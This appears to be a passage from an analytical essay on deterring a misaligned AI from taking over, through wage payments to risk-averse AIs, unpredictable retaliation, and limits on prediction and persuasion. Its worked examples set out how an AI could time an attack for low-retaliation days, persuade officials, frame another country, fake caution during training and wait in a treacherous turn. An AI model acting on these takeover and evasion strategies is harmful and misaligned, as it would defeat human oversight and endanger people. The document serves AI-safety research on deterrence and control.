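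Copies of an AI might not share a goal. Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power only for itself, just as clones of a selfish person would not automatically work for one another. Such a copy would try to avoid its own deletion but care little about what happened to the other copies. If the copies did share a goal, they could let one of them take the risk, and the only setback to that goal would come from what humans then did to the others.

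If one copy of an AI attacked, humans might well shut down all the others. Copies of one system are likely to be aligned or misaligned together, so an attack by one is good evidence against the rest. Humans would therefore have a sensible reason to shut down every copy, and the AI could expect them to do so without thinking them vengeful. However, this also means that a copy could behave well and still be shut down because another copy attacked.

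### The $394 bargain

Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motivations. Threats and payments change its options. Thornley and MacAskill propose changing its motivations as well, by training AIs to be risk-averse about resources so that a small payment is enough to keep a misaligned AI from rebelling.

They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which means that the agent accepts and rejects the same gambles however rich it is. Their example uses the utility function

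u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Having nothing scores 0, $100 scores 0.63, $394 scores 0.98, and no amount of wealth scores more than 1. The AI would gain almost nothing from going from $1,000 to the whole universe.

Now suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. It thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promised and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. Rebelling scores 0.5. Cooperating for $394 scores 0.51 × 0.9806, which is just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand about 98% of the universe.

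If p is the chance that a takeover succeeds and q is the chance that humans pay, the smallest payment that works is

100 × ln(q / (q − p))

With q at 90%, the AI would cooperate for about $81. If q is no higher than p, no payment is enough.

Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying every running copy much more, in case the copies don't care about one another or humans have misjudged how risk-averse they are. An AI one ten-thousandth as risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a superintelligent system. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because an AI about eight times as risk-averse as the one in the example would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

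In the first worked example, retaliation that wrecked power stations and chip factories cut the value of victory by four-fifths. The same threat would not affect this kind of AI, because a fifth of the universe is still far more than it can use. To deter it, humans would have to threaten to leave it with almost nothing. If they had a 10% chance of carrying out that threat after a successful takeover, p would in effect fall from 50% to 45%, and the necessary payment would fall from about $393 to $214.

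But if the same temper made humans less reliable, q would fall too. If the AI thought they were only 44% likely to pay, no payment would be large enough. For an AI like this one, erratic humans are safer only if their temper lowers its chance of keeping what it seizes by more than it lowers its chance of receiving what they promised.

### Unpredictable humans as a reason to take over

Cooperation may be riskier than it looks if the AI cares about something other than its pay. Thornley and MacAskill consider this problem in an appendix. A paperclip-maker that cooperates and spends its wages on paperclips will slightly change where people are and when they meet. Different children will be born, and they will found different companies and buy different products, so the number of paperclips in the world could end up much higher or lower. A successful takeover would remove this uncertainty, which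 gives a risk-averse AI a reason to rebel.

To see how strong the reason is, they suppose a successful takeover yields 1,000 extra paperclips and each dollar of wages buys one. They then add random noise to every outcome except a successful takeover, so the noise affects the AI whether humans pay it, refuse to pay it or defeat its rebellion.

It is easiest to work with the amount by which each outcome falls short of the maximum score of 1. This shortfall is e^(−0.01w), where w now counts paperclips, and the AI wants its average shortfall to be as small as possible. Adding noise multiplies the average shortfall of an outcome by a factor M, which grows as the noise gets wilder. If x is the payment, the AI cooperates when

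M × (0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x)) < 0.5M + 0.5e^(−10)

The left side covers the chances that humans pay or refuse to pay, and the right side covers a failed or successful rebellion.

Without noise, M is 1 and the AI cooperates if offered anything worth more than 392.95 paperclips. As the noise grows without limit, this threshold rises only to 393.18.

The increase is tiny because M multiplies both sides. With a payment of 394, the bracket on the left is 0.4999, slightly less than the 0.5 on the right, however large M becomes. A successful takeover removes the noise, but the AI is then so close to the maximum score that it has almost nothing left to gain. The last term on the right, about 0.00002, is the amount by which 1,000 paperclips fall short of perfect success. Without noise, this term counts slightly against rebelling. Heavy noise makes it negligible, which accounts for the extra 0.23 of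 a paperclip. If a takeover yielded far more than 1,000 paperclips, this difference would disappear.

The result depends on the special form of the CARA function, because the noise would not factor out so neatly for most other kinds of risk aversion. M must also be finite. The noise must not affect p or q, so the result covers the general unpredictability of human society but not the danger that humans break their promise or shut the AI down.

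The most important assumption here is that the noise is equally bad whether the AI cooperates or rebels and fails. In an extension that relaxes this assumption, no payment would be enough if M were more than about 2% larger for an AI that cooperated than for one that failed. If failure brought no noise, noise under cooperation with a standard deviation of about 20 paperclips would make M that much larger. The margin is small because the AI thinks humans are only slightly more likely to pay than its plan is to succeed. With a 90% chance of payment, M could be almost five times as large under cooperation before every deal failed.

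If M were instead more than twice as high after a failed attack as under cooperation, the AI would cooperate without being offered anything in return. Noise with a standard deviation of about 118 paperclips would be enough if it occurred only after a failed attack. Human unpredictability can therefore deter this AI very effectively when it follows an attack, but a small amount can ruin a deal if the AI faces it when cooperating.

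Another appendix considers whether an AI might want power in order to prevent a catastrophe. The function has no lower limit, so the AI cares enormously about very bad outcomes. In the example, blue paperclips are good, red ones are bad, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red ones. A successful takeover would prevent it, so rebelling cuts the chance to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but in just over half of the cases where the catastrophe happens, the AI has been paid and can make 394 blue paperclips. That leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe with no blue paperclips to offset any of the harm. The AI cares enough about this partial offset that it narrowly prefers to cooperate.

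### Objections to paying risk-averse AIs

One critic in the online discussion of the proposal argued that wages don't help much if humans can still take everything away. An AI with some savings would face a small chance each day that its developer would seize them, through error or a change in politics. Over the years, the cumulative risk could exceed the one-off risk of an escape attempt. Thornley replied that an AI of this kind cares mostly about its next $400, which it would earn in 40 days at $10 a day. With a 0.1% daily risk of losing everything, it would have a 96% chance of getting through those 40 days, despite a roughly 97% chance of losing everything within ten years.

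This would make the AI behave like the impatient AIs in Saklakov's model, which had little to gain from escaping a recurring risk of shutdown. The reply is most convincing if the AI spends its wages as it earns them. If it kept $10,000 in an account that humans could freeze, it could lose a lot by staying, although it would also lose the money if it tried to escape and failed.

The same critic asked what would happen if somebody else threatened the AI, such as a foreign government that said it would bomb the AI's data centre unless the AI secretly helped it. Thornley answered that the developer can usually see what the AI does, has a record of keeping its word and can stop paying it at any time. The foreign government might punish the AI even if it helped, or fail to notice if it refused, and the threat might be a test by the developer. A risk-averse AI would respond to whichever party's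 rewards and punishments depended more reliably on its behaviour. If that is right, a developer that punished AIs erratically would make it easier for outsiders to win them over.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried about losing "warning shots", failed takeover attempts that might alert people to the danger. If weaker AIs never rebelled, the first attempt might come from one too strong to stop. MacAskill replied that an AI could reveal its misalignment in return for payment, which would provide similar evidence without the damage. Another critic thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a paid confession. That seems likely, but relying on failed takeovers risks a successful one.

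Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal would not deter an AI that was nearly certain to win. With a guaranteed salary worth $800, the example AI would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. They hope humans could pay earlier, weaker systems to help align later ones.

They also consider whether an AI might reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. The preference looks foolish, but it satisfies the standard axioms that ambiguity aversion violates. Many risk-averse people would accept a favourable gamble if they could repeat it often enough, because wins and losses tend to even out. A CARA agent that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set, so it has no such reason to change its mind. An AI could still find the preference strange and drop it for some other reason.

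### From small gambles to a takeover

The most important objection is that nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world. Developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carried over. One critic thought a badly misaligned AI was unlikely to generalize this way. Thornley agreed that nobody could be confident that the caution would carry over, but thought the chance good enough to justify trying.

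Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested the idea on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. After training it to be risk-averse when little was at stake, they gave it choices between a safe "Cooperate" option and riskier ones with astronomically large prizes. The original model cooperated about 2% of the time. Training it on worked examples of risk-averse choices raised this to about 70%, and other methods to between 39% and 70%. The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough to be a failsafe.

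In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described the desired character in short statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as though they were always given these statements. Without seeing the test's format in training, the models did about as well on the test as models trained on that format. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", the new method did much better on two of the models and no better on the other two. The largest model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

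All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. The researchers treat this as a side effect to watch, though it might help deterrence, because an impatient AI has less to gain from seizing power.

These tests are limited because they use imaginary money and tell the model the odds. In a typical question, the model must imagine that it has $70,000 in the bank and choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, losing the $70,000 if it is unlucky. An AI considering a real takeover would have to estimate the odds itself, and Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that it might be cautious at roulette but still take large risks to rebel. A misaligned AI that understood its training might also pretend to be cautious until it had a real opportunity to seize power. They reply that risk aversion is simple and quick to teach, so developers might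 instil it before an AI was capable of such pretence. They cite an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

Developers would probably have to train for risk aversion deliberately, because *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral than older ones. Claude Opus 5 was an exception.

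## Whether an AI could predict, influence or survive retaliation

An AI could reduce the risk of retaliation by learning when people are least likely to retaliate, talking them out of it, or putting itself beyond their reach. Any of these could stop a threat from deterring the AI, even if humans fully intended to carry it out.

### Calm days and angry days

Suppose humans would retaliate against a takeover attempt with a probability of 20% on half of all days and 80% on the other half, depending on who is on duty and their mood. An attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if the chance of retaliation is below 40%. If the AI can't tell which kind of day it is, it faces a 50% chance whenever it acts, so it holds back, but if it can tell, it waits for a 20% day and attacks.

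The AI doesn't have to be a very good judge of the day. If its reading is correct with probability a, the chance of retaliation on a day that looks calm is

0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)

This falls below 40% once a is more than two-thirds. Two independent clues that are each right only 60% of the time would also bring it below 40% if the AI acted only when both pointed to a calm day, which would happen on about a quarter of days.

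Making calm days rare is only a limited deterrent to a patient AI that can reliably recognise them. If only one day in a hundred were calm, the average chance of retaliation would be about 79%, but the AI would need to wait only a few months for a calm day. Deterring such an AI depends almost entirely on the lowest chance of retaliation it can recognise, rather than on the average.

The AI's uncertainty in this example has more than one source. One is ignorance of what kind of day it is, which the AI can reduce by watching people. But even on a day it knows to be calm, there is a 20% chance of retaliation. If that chance came from a physical random process, such as radioactive decay, no amount of watching would remove it. It might instead come from a crisis team whose decision has causes that are knowable in principle but too numerous and delicate to work out.

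Humans could eliminate days when retaliation is unlikely by handing the decision to a device that has a 50% chance of retaliating on any given day. An AI that understood the device perfectly would still face a 50% chance of retaliation.

An AI that predicts retaliation poorly can also be more dangerous than one that can't predict it at all. Suppose the AI's readings were right 60% of the time but it believed they were right 90% of the time. On a day that looked calm, it would estimate a 26% chance of retaliation and attack, when the real chance was 44%, which should have deterred it.

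### How predictable people are

People are bad at being random without a device. When psychologists ask them to make up a series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built machines that played a coin-guessing game against people. The machines tracked how each player reacted to winning and losing, and won more often than they lost.

Practice helps people act unpredictably. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that top players at Wimbledon mixed serves to the left and right in roughly the optimal proportions under game theory, though they switched sides too often to be random. But tennis players serve thousands of times, and people have no comparable practice at retaliating against an AI.

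Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi suggest one reason why people differ in this respect. They propose that to play a repeated competitive game well, a player has to stop simply repeating whatever has worked and reason about what the opponent believes. This takes mental effort, and some people may not do it. Someone who keeps repeating what has worked is easy to anticipate.

Language models can now use such habits to predict people's choices in many situations. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when an experiment had a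 new cover story, an added option or a kind of reasoning problem missing from its training.

Centaur's lead was consistent but not large. Its average score was equivalent to giving a probability of about 64% to each choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Some experiments were much harder to predict than others.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. An AI planning a takeover might not need to know why people behave as they do if it could predict their behaviour correctly. The objection matters more in an unprecedented situation, where past behaviour may be a poor guide unless the AI understands what produced it.

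Later work has tried to predict particular people. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 591 people complete several tasks each, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. The gains were small. In social tasks such as the ultimatum game, when the model had seen only the person's behaviour in a different category of task, it typically gave their actual choice a probability of 31%, compared with 30% for Centaur.

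*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental data. Chiron predicted individual responses correctly about 50% of the time across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose models. It was much better at predicting how groups respond, getting the direction of the effect right about 90% of the time in experiments it had not seen. An AI might therefore be able to predict that a certain provocation will make officials angrier, but not what any one official will do.

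Ye and colleagues note that general-purpose models also tend to make simulated people too alike and to exaggerate how strongly people respond to an experiment. Chiron's errors in estimating the size of such effects were 82% to 94% smaller than those models' errors. An AI with these faults could easily be the overconfident one in the example, which attacks on a day when the real risk should have stopped it.

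Studies differ on how much information about a particular person helps a model predict that person's choices. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), models predicted individual decisions with 68% precision, but they did almost as well when researchers replaced the person's side of an earlier conversation with random text, because they were relying on what people usually do. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on one choice problem was 13.6% with only the problem, 43.2% with added demographic details and an instruction to answer like a human, and 86.4% with the person's earlier conversation. These figures come from a single problem, so the size of the increase may not be typical.

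Some of these figures are close to the two-thirds accuracy that the AI in the example needed. But they come from low-stakes choices that researchers can observe thousands of times. No AI can train on past human responses to a takeover, and a few dozen people might decide how to respond. The figures show that a machine can learn people's habits, but not how far those habits would hold in such a crisis.

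### Chaos and missing data

There may also be limits to prediction that no amount of intelligence can overcome. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases its argument on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the place. More precise measurements extend the forecast only a little. If the uncertainty doubled every day, for example, measurements a thousand times as precise would add about ten days.

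Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. It is still an open question whether the whole brain does, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. This would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

However, an AI deciding whether to attack needs only the odds of retaliation, not a prediction of what people will do. A forecaster can't tell whether it will rain in London on a particular day next April, but can look up how often it rains there in that month. Similarly, an AI that knew today's chance of retaliation was 20% would attack without knowing whether people would retaliate. Chaos protects humans only if the odds themselves shift in ways the AI can't track. Heninger and Johnson say that this happens in some chaotic systems,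 though the statistics of simpler ones are predictable.

Readers of the essay replied that a good plan doesn't have to depend on prediction. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where its path is easy to control. Similarly, an AI could disable a missile base instead of working out whether the crew would fire. Another reader observed that people who base decisions on high-quality randomness, from a source the AI can't influence, would be hard to steer with small nudges. This is another argument for the device over the angry official.

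Humans can also limit what an AI knows about them. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that developers train AI on the methods they use to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. Keeping such material out of training would help, but officials who use AI to write emails and prepare briefings may be supplying much better evidence of how they think.

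### Ismail's theorem

A theorem in game theory seems to promise humans more than this. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, considers a person and a machine playing games against each other and proves that these four assumptions can't all be true:

- The machine is superhuman, both in games where one side's gain is the other's loss and in games where both can gain.
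- The person is strategically unpredictable.
- The person has access to the machine's strategy.
- The person is rational.

Unpredictable humans rule out superhuman AI only if they are also rational and have access to the machine's strategy. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) explains that an AI may outperform people in every game if they can't choose the best action, don't know or understand the machine's strategy, or are predictable.

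A simple game (not Ismail's own example) shows why unpredictability can limit a clever opponent. A person and a machine each show heads or tails, and the machine wins if they match. If the person decides by tossing a fair coin, the machine wins half the time however intelligent it is. If the person could also read the machine's strategy and found that it favoured heads, they could win more than half the time by showing tails.

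The assumptions fit badly with deterrence. An AI might believe threats from humans vengeful enough to wreck their own power grid to punish it, but a rational player chooses the action that is best for them. If humans have to be rational for the theorem to apply, they can't also rely on irrational anger to make their threats credible. Access is also a problem, because an AI planning a takeover would try to hide its strategy, and researchers cannot reliably read a large model's plans from its internal workings.

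War also differs from the games in which unpredictability protects the weaker player. The coin-tosser is safe because the rules make heads and tails equally good for the machine. An AI with a 99% chance of winning, whatever humans do, loses almost nothing by not knowing what they will do. Ismail's definition of "superhuman" is very demanding. An AI that could only break even at the coin game would not meet it, but might still win a war.

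The theorem supports two practical measures: restricting access to data that would make particular people predictable, and letting selected researchers study the strategies of very capable machines. Neither guarantees that humans would remain a match for such machines.

### Talking people out of retaliating

An AI that can't predict people may still be able to change what they do. Chasnov and Ratliff (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested learning algorithms in games with human players. Such games can settle into several different stable outcomes, and the machine could select among them by adapting as the person adapted to it. An AI that worked with officials every day would have many chances to shape their habits this way long before any confrontation.

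There is also good evidence that language models can change people's minds by arguing with them. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The following year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments on political persuasion with 19 models and almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

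Generous, Cook and Pruet cite a controversial Swiss experiment on a Reddit forum, in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did. But users post on that forum because they want their opinions challenged. A general whose country is under attack would probably be less open to argument, especially from the attacker. The AI would do better to speak through people the general trusted, or to begin persuading the general long before the attack.

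Whether many decision-makers are harder to sway than one depends on how they reach a joint decision. Suppose ten officials all favour retaliation and the AI has an independent 15% chance of changing each one's mind.

| Who must favour retaliation | How many the AI must persuade | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **One official who decides alone** | That official | 15% |
| **Any one of the ten** | All ten | Less than one in 100 million |
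| **At least six of the ten** | Five | 1% |
| **All ten** | One | 80% |

If each member of a group can retaliate alone, an AI would have to dissuade all of them, which is much harder than dissuading a single decision-maker. If each has a veto, it is much easier, because the AI needs to persuade only one. Governments usually put vetoes on their most destructive weapons because they reasonably fear accidents. Giving ten officials the power to act alone would bring back the problem of unconditional risk.

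The officials might not be independent either. If they all rely on the same AI system for advice, or see the same false report, one message could change all ten minds at once. The chance would then be 15% whatever voting rule they used. Research on how AI affects group decisions is still early. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) includes 20 games of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and accusation, in which one person played with seven language models. Twenty games are too few to show how a crisis committee would behave.

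An AI could also direct people's desire for revenge at somebody else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former American officials and other experts played members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible until the second half, when they learned that AI agents had acted on their own.

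The players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so an AI that made its attack look Chinese could turn the two countries against each other when they most needed to cooperate.

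Even a moderate chance of such a mistake weakens deterrence. If humans would retaliate half the time when they knew who had attacked them, but had a 40% chance of blaming somebody else, the AI would face a 30% risk of retaliation instead of 50%. In the example of the calm and angry days, that would be low enough for it to attack on any day. The players did identify some measures that are harder to misdirect than revenge because they would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

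### What humans could still do afterwards

Nuclear strategists in the 1950s worried that a surprise attack could destroy a country's bombers on the ground and leave it unable to retaliate. Their solution was second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Missile submarines provide it because an enemy is unlikely to find them all at once.

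To retaliate after an AI takeover, humans would need weapons or other means that had survived. They would also have to identify the attacker, decide to respond and do damage that the AI cared about. If each of these steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous ones had, the overall chance of effective retaliation would be 24%. This is above the 18% needed to deter the AI in the first worked example. If each step had a 60% chance, the overall chance would be 13% and the AI would attack.

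Humans are more likely to keep some ability to retaliate if they have many different means of doing so. If ten independent means each had a 20% chance of surviving, humans would have an 89% chance of keeping at least one. If all ten depended on the same computer network, the chance might be no better than 20%. Generous, Cook and Pruet recommend preparing many different means of attack, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, because AI may find weaknesses in existing weapons faster than governments can fix them. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take about ten years. Their recommendation concerns hostile states, and they warn that it could start an arms race, but the case for variety also applies to a hostile AI.

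*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three ways the United States could respond on short notice to an AI that had spread around the world. It finds none of them reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do in practice. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. The pulse could also harm humans more than the AI, especially if the AI had shielded robots or backups.

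Another option is to shut down the internet. Its address system relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 13 went down, most attempts to look up an address would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder, because it has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and humans would then have to coordinate the rest of their response offline.

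The last option is to release other software against the AI. Some programs could multiply and use up the computing power it needed, while others could find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative. A program searching for the AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But the restrictions that kept the program under human control might also stop it from defeating the AI.

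Vermeer deliberately leaves out ways to deter, coerce or persuade an AI. Humans could deter an AI without being able to destroy it, if they could do enough damage to make an attack not worth the risk. Cutting its copies off from one another for a month would not defeat it, but could be a serious punishment. The electromagnetic pulse is a poor threat as well as a poor weapon, because it would hurt humans so badly that the AI would have reason to doubt they would use it.

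The paper also assumes that the AI can keep running without human maintainers. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and replace its chips would be much easier to punish, since workers could refuse to do this. More local measures might also work against an AI that had not yet spread, and Vermeer suggests that the authorities might prefer to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. They would need to prepare for this. The players in the RAND exercises thought the American government had little ability to shut down compromised machines, and some suggested building physical switches into them.

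Some analysts are more hopeful about what would survive. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from attacks by a superintelligence. Such safeguards would mainly deter by denial, but humans could also use whatever they had protected to strike back. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of US-China rivalry, includes the argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If so, nuclear forces might also survive an AI's first move. It is less clear what humans would aim them at, since many data centres are close to the people the weapons are supposed to protect.

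### A middle range of AI power

Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that a powerful rogue AI would share the incentives deterrence relies on. They also argue that economic sanctions, legal penalties and even military force may lose their effect once an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

An AI could gain the abilities to predict, influence and survive retaliation gradually, and some before others. For instance, it might copy itself easily while still depending on a human-run power grid. This suggests that the threat of punishment could deter an AI of intermediate capability, which would probably win but could still suffer from retaliation. A weaker AI expects a takeover to fail, so it complies whether or not humans would retaliate. A much more powerful AI expects to win and to be out of reach afterwards, so the threat would have little effect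 on it.

The first worked example can show how wide this range might be. In it, complying is worth 60, victory 100 and victory followed by retaliation 20. Suppose that the chance of retaliation always equals the chance that a takeover fails, and that both fall as the AI becomes more powerful.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance of retaliation afterwards | Value of attempting if humans never retaliate | Value of attempting with this risk | What the AI does |
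|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 30 | Complies either way |
| 70% | 30% | 70 | 53 | Complies only because of the risk |
| 80% | 20% | 80 | 67 | Attempts a takeover |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 91 | Attempts a takeover |

Without any risk of retaliation, the AI would attempt a takeover once its chance of success passed 60%. The risk would raise that threshold to 75%, so it would change the AI's decision only when the chance of success was between 60% and 75%.

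The top of the range depends on how well the means of retaliation survive. If humans could keep a 40% chance of retaliating however powerful the AI became, they could deter it until its chance of success reached 88%. With a chance above 50%, they could deter it even if it were certain to win, because winning would be worth less to it than complying. Humans would gain more from a few means of retaliation that the AI could not disable than from a reputation for retaliating in anger.

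Better prediction and persuasion would lower the top of the range again. In the table, an AI with a 70% chance of success complies because it faces a 30% risk of retaliation. If it could find a day when the risk was only 10%, or lower the risk to 10% by persuading people not to retaliate, an attempt would be worth 64 and it would go ahead. An AI is likely to improve at planning, prediction and persuasion together, so it may leave the range sooner than its chance of success alone would suggest.

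Nobody knows the limits of the capability range in which human unpredictability could deter an AI. Many players in the RAND exercises thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread as widely as the one in the scenario. This suggests that an AI could move beyond the range well before it was superhuman at everything. Humans could widen the range by preparing, but an AI could wait until it was capable enough to be beyond it.

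Threats between governments to sabotage each other's AI projects, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), are meant to deter governments rather than an AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether they would work even between states, since the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and sabotage might not stop a project for long. Successful threats might delay the arrival of an AI too powerful to deter. But they would give the AI itself no reason to obey its developers, because they do not depend on whether it does.

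## Whether retaliation teaches an AI to wait

An AI that humans can punish today may be too powerful for them to punish next year. If it expects to become more capable, it can respond to a threat by complying for now and attacking later.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates more reliably as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. In Bostrom's story, driverless trucks crash less often as their software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sealed environment, see only good behaviour, and let it out. A threat of retaliation could similarly seem to work while the AI was only waiting until it was strong enough to strike.

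Researchers have had trouble getting a treacherous turn to arise by itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt with simple agents that learn by trial and error. The environment included a stand-in for a human observer, and the rewards favoured a turn, but no agent learned one. The team could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data or giving agents examples to imitate.

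*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) suggests why trial and error might not teach an AI to wait. An AI has a reason to wait only if it expects the threat of modification to end some day, and it is unlikely to discover this by experiment. It would have to infer it, or start with some suspicion that training won't last forever. The failed experiments are therefore weak evidence about an AI that can reason about its own situation. The expectation doesn't have to be correct, so an AI might wait for an opportunity that never comes.

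### A model of when to attack

A takeover always succeeds in Saklakov's model, so the model leaves out any gain from waiting. The following model includes that gain, but it is only illustrative and does not come from published work.

A successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, and a failed one is worth 0, as is never trying. The chance of success is 50% now and will be 60% in the next period. As before, γ is the AI's discount factor and p is the unconditional risk, the chance per period that humans shut the AI down while it complies. Attacking now is worth 0.5, so the AI waits if

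γ(1 − p) × 0.6 > 0.5

With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI waits if the risk of shutdown is below about 16% and attacks now if it is higher. Waiting is worth 0.564 at a 5% risk and 0.475 at a 20% risk.

Now suppose humans punish failed attempts, so that failure is worth −0.5 to the AI. Attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Attacking in the next period would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 0.317 after discounting and accounting for a 20% risk of shutdown. The AI therefore waits, whereas without the punishment the same risk would have made it attack now. With the punishment, only a shutdown risk above about 37% would make it attack immediately.

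If humans punish failed attempts to take power, an AI has a reason to wait until it is stronger and less likely to fail. But if humans might act against it whatever it does, it has a reason to try sooner, because it faces that risk for as long as it waits. Erratic humans would probably create both incentives, so they could push the AI either way.

The effect is larger over several periods. In the next table, the AI's chance of success keeps rising by ten percentage points per period until it reaches 100%. The last two columns show the overall chance that the AI takes over, allowing for the chance that humans shut it down first.

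| Shutdown risk per period | Attacks at this chance of success if failure costs nothing | Attacks at this chance if failure costs 0.5 | Overall chance of takeover if failure costs nothing | Overall chance if failure costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| 15% | 60% | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 42% |

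At a 20% risk, for example, the threat of punishment makes the AI wait three periods and attack with much better odds.

Revenge after a successful takeover doesn't affect the AI's timing if it is equally likely in every period, because it reduces the value of attacking now and later in the same proportion. It encourages waiting only if the AI expects to become harder to hurt. Suppose revenge would destroy four-fifths of the prize, and its likelihood falls from 50% now to 40% in the next period. With a 20% risk of shutdown and no other cost of failure, attacking now is worth 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.32, so the AI waits.

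A severe enough punishment would stop the AI from attacking at all, but the severity needed rises steeply with its chance of success. If the AI gets nothing by complying, deterring an attempt with a 50% chance of success requires a loss from failure at least as large as the gain from success. The loss must be at least 9 times the gain if the chance is 90%, and 99 times if it is 99%. If the AI keeps improving, a punishment of fixed severity therefore only postpones the attack.

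### What humans get from the delay

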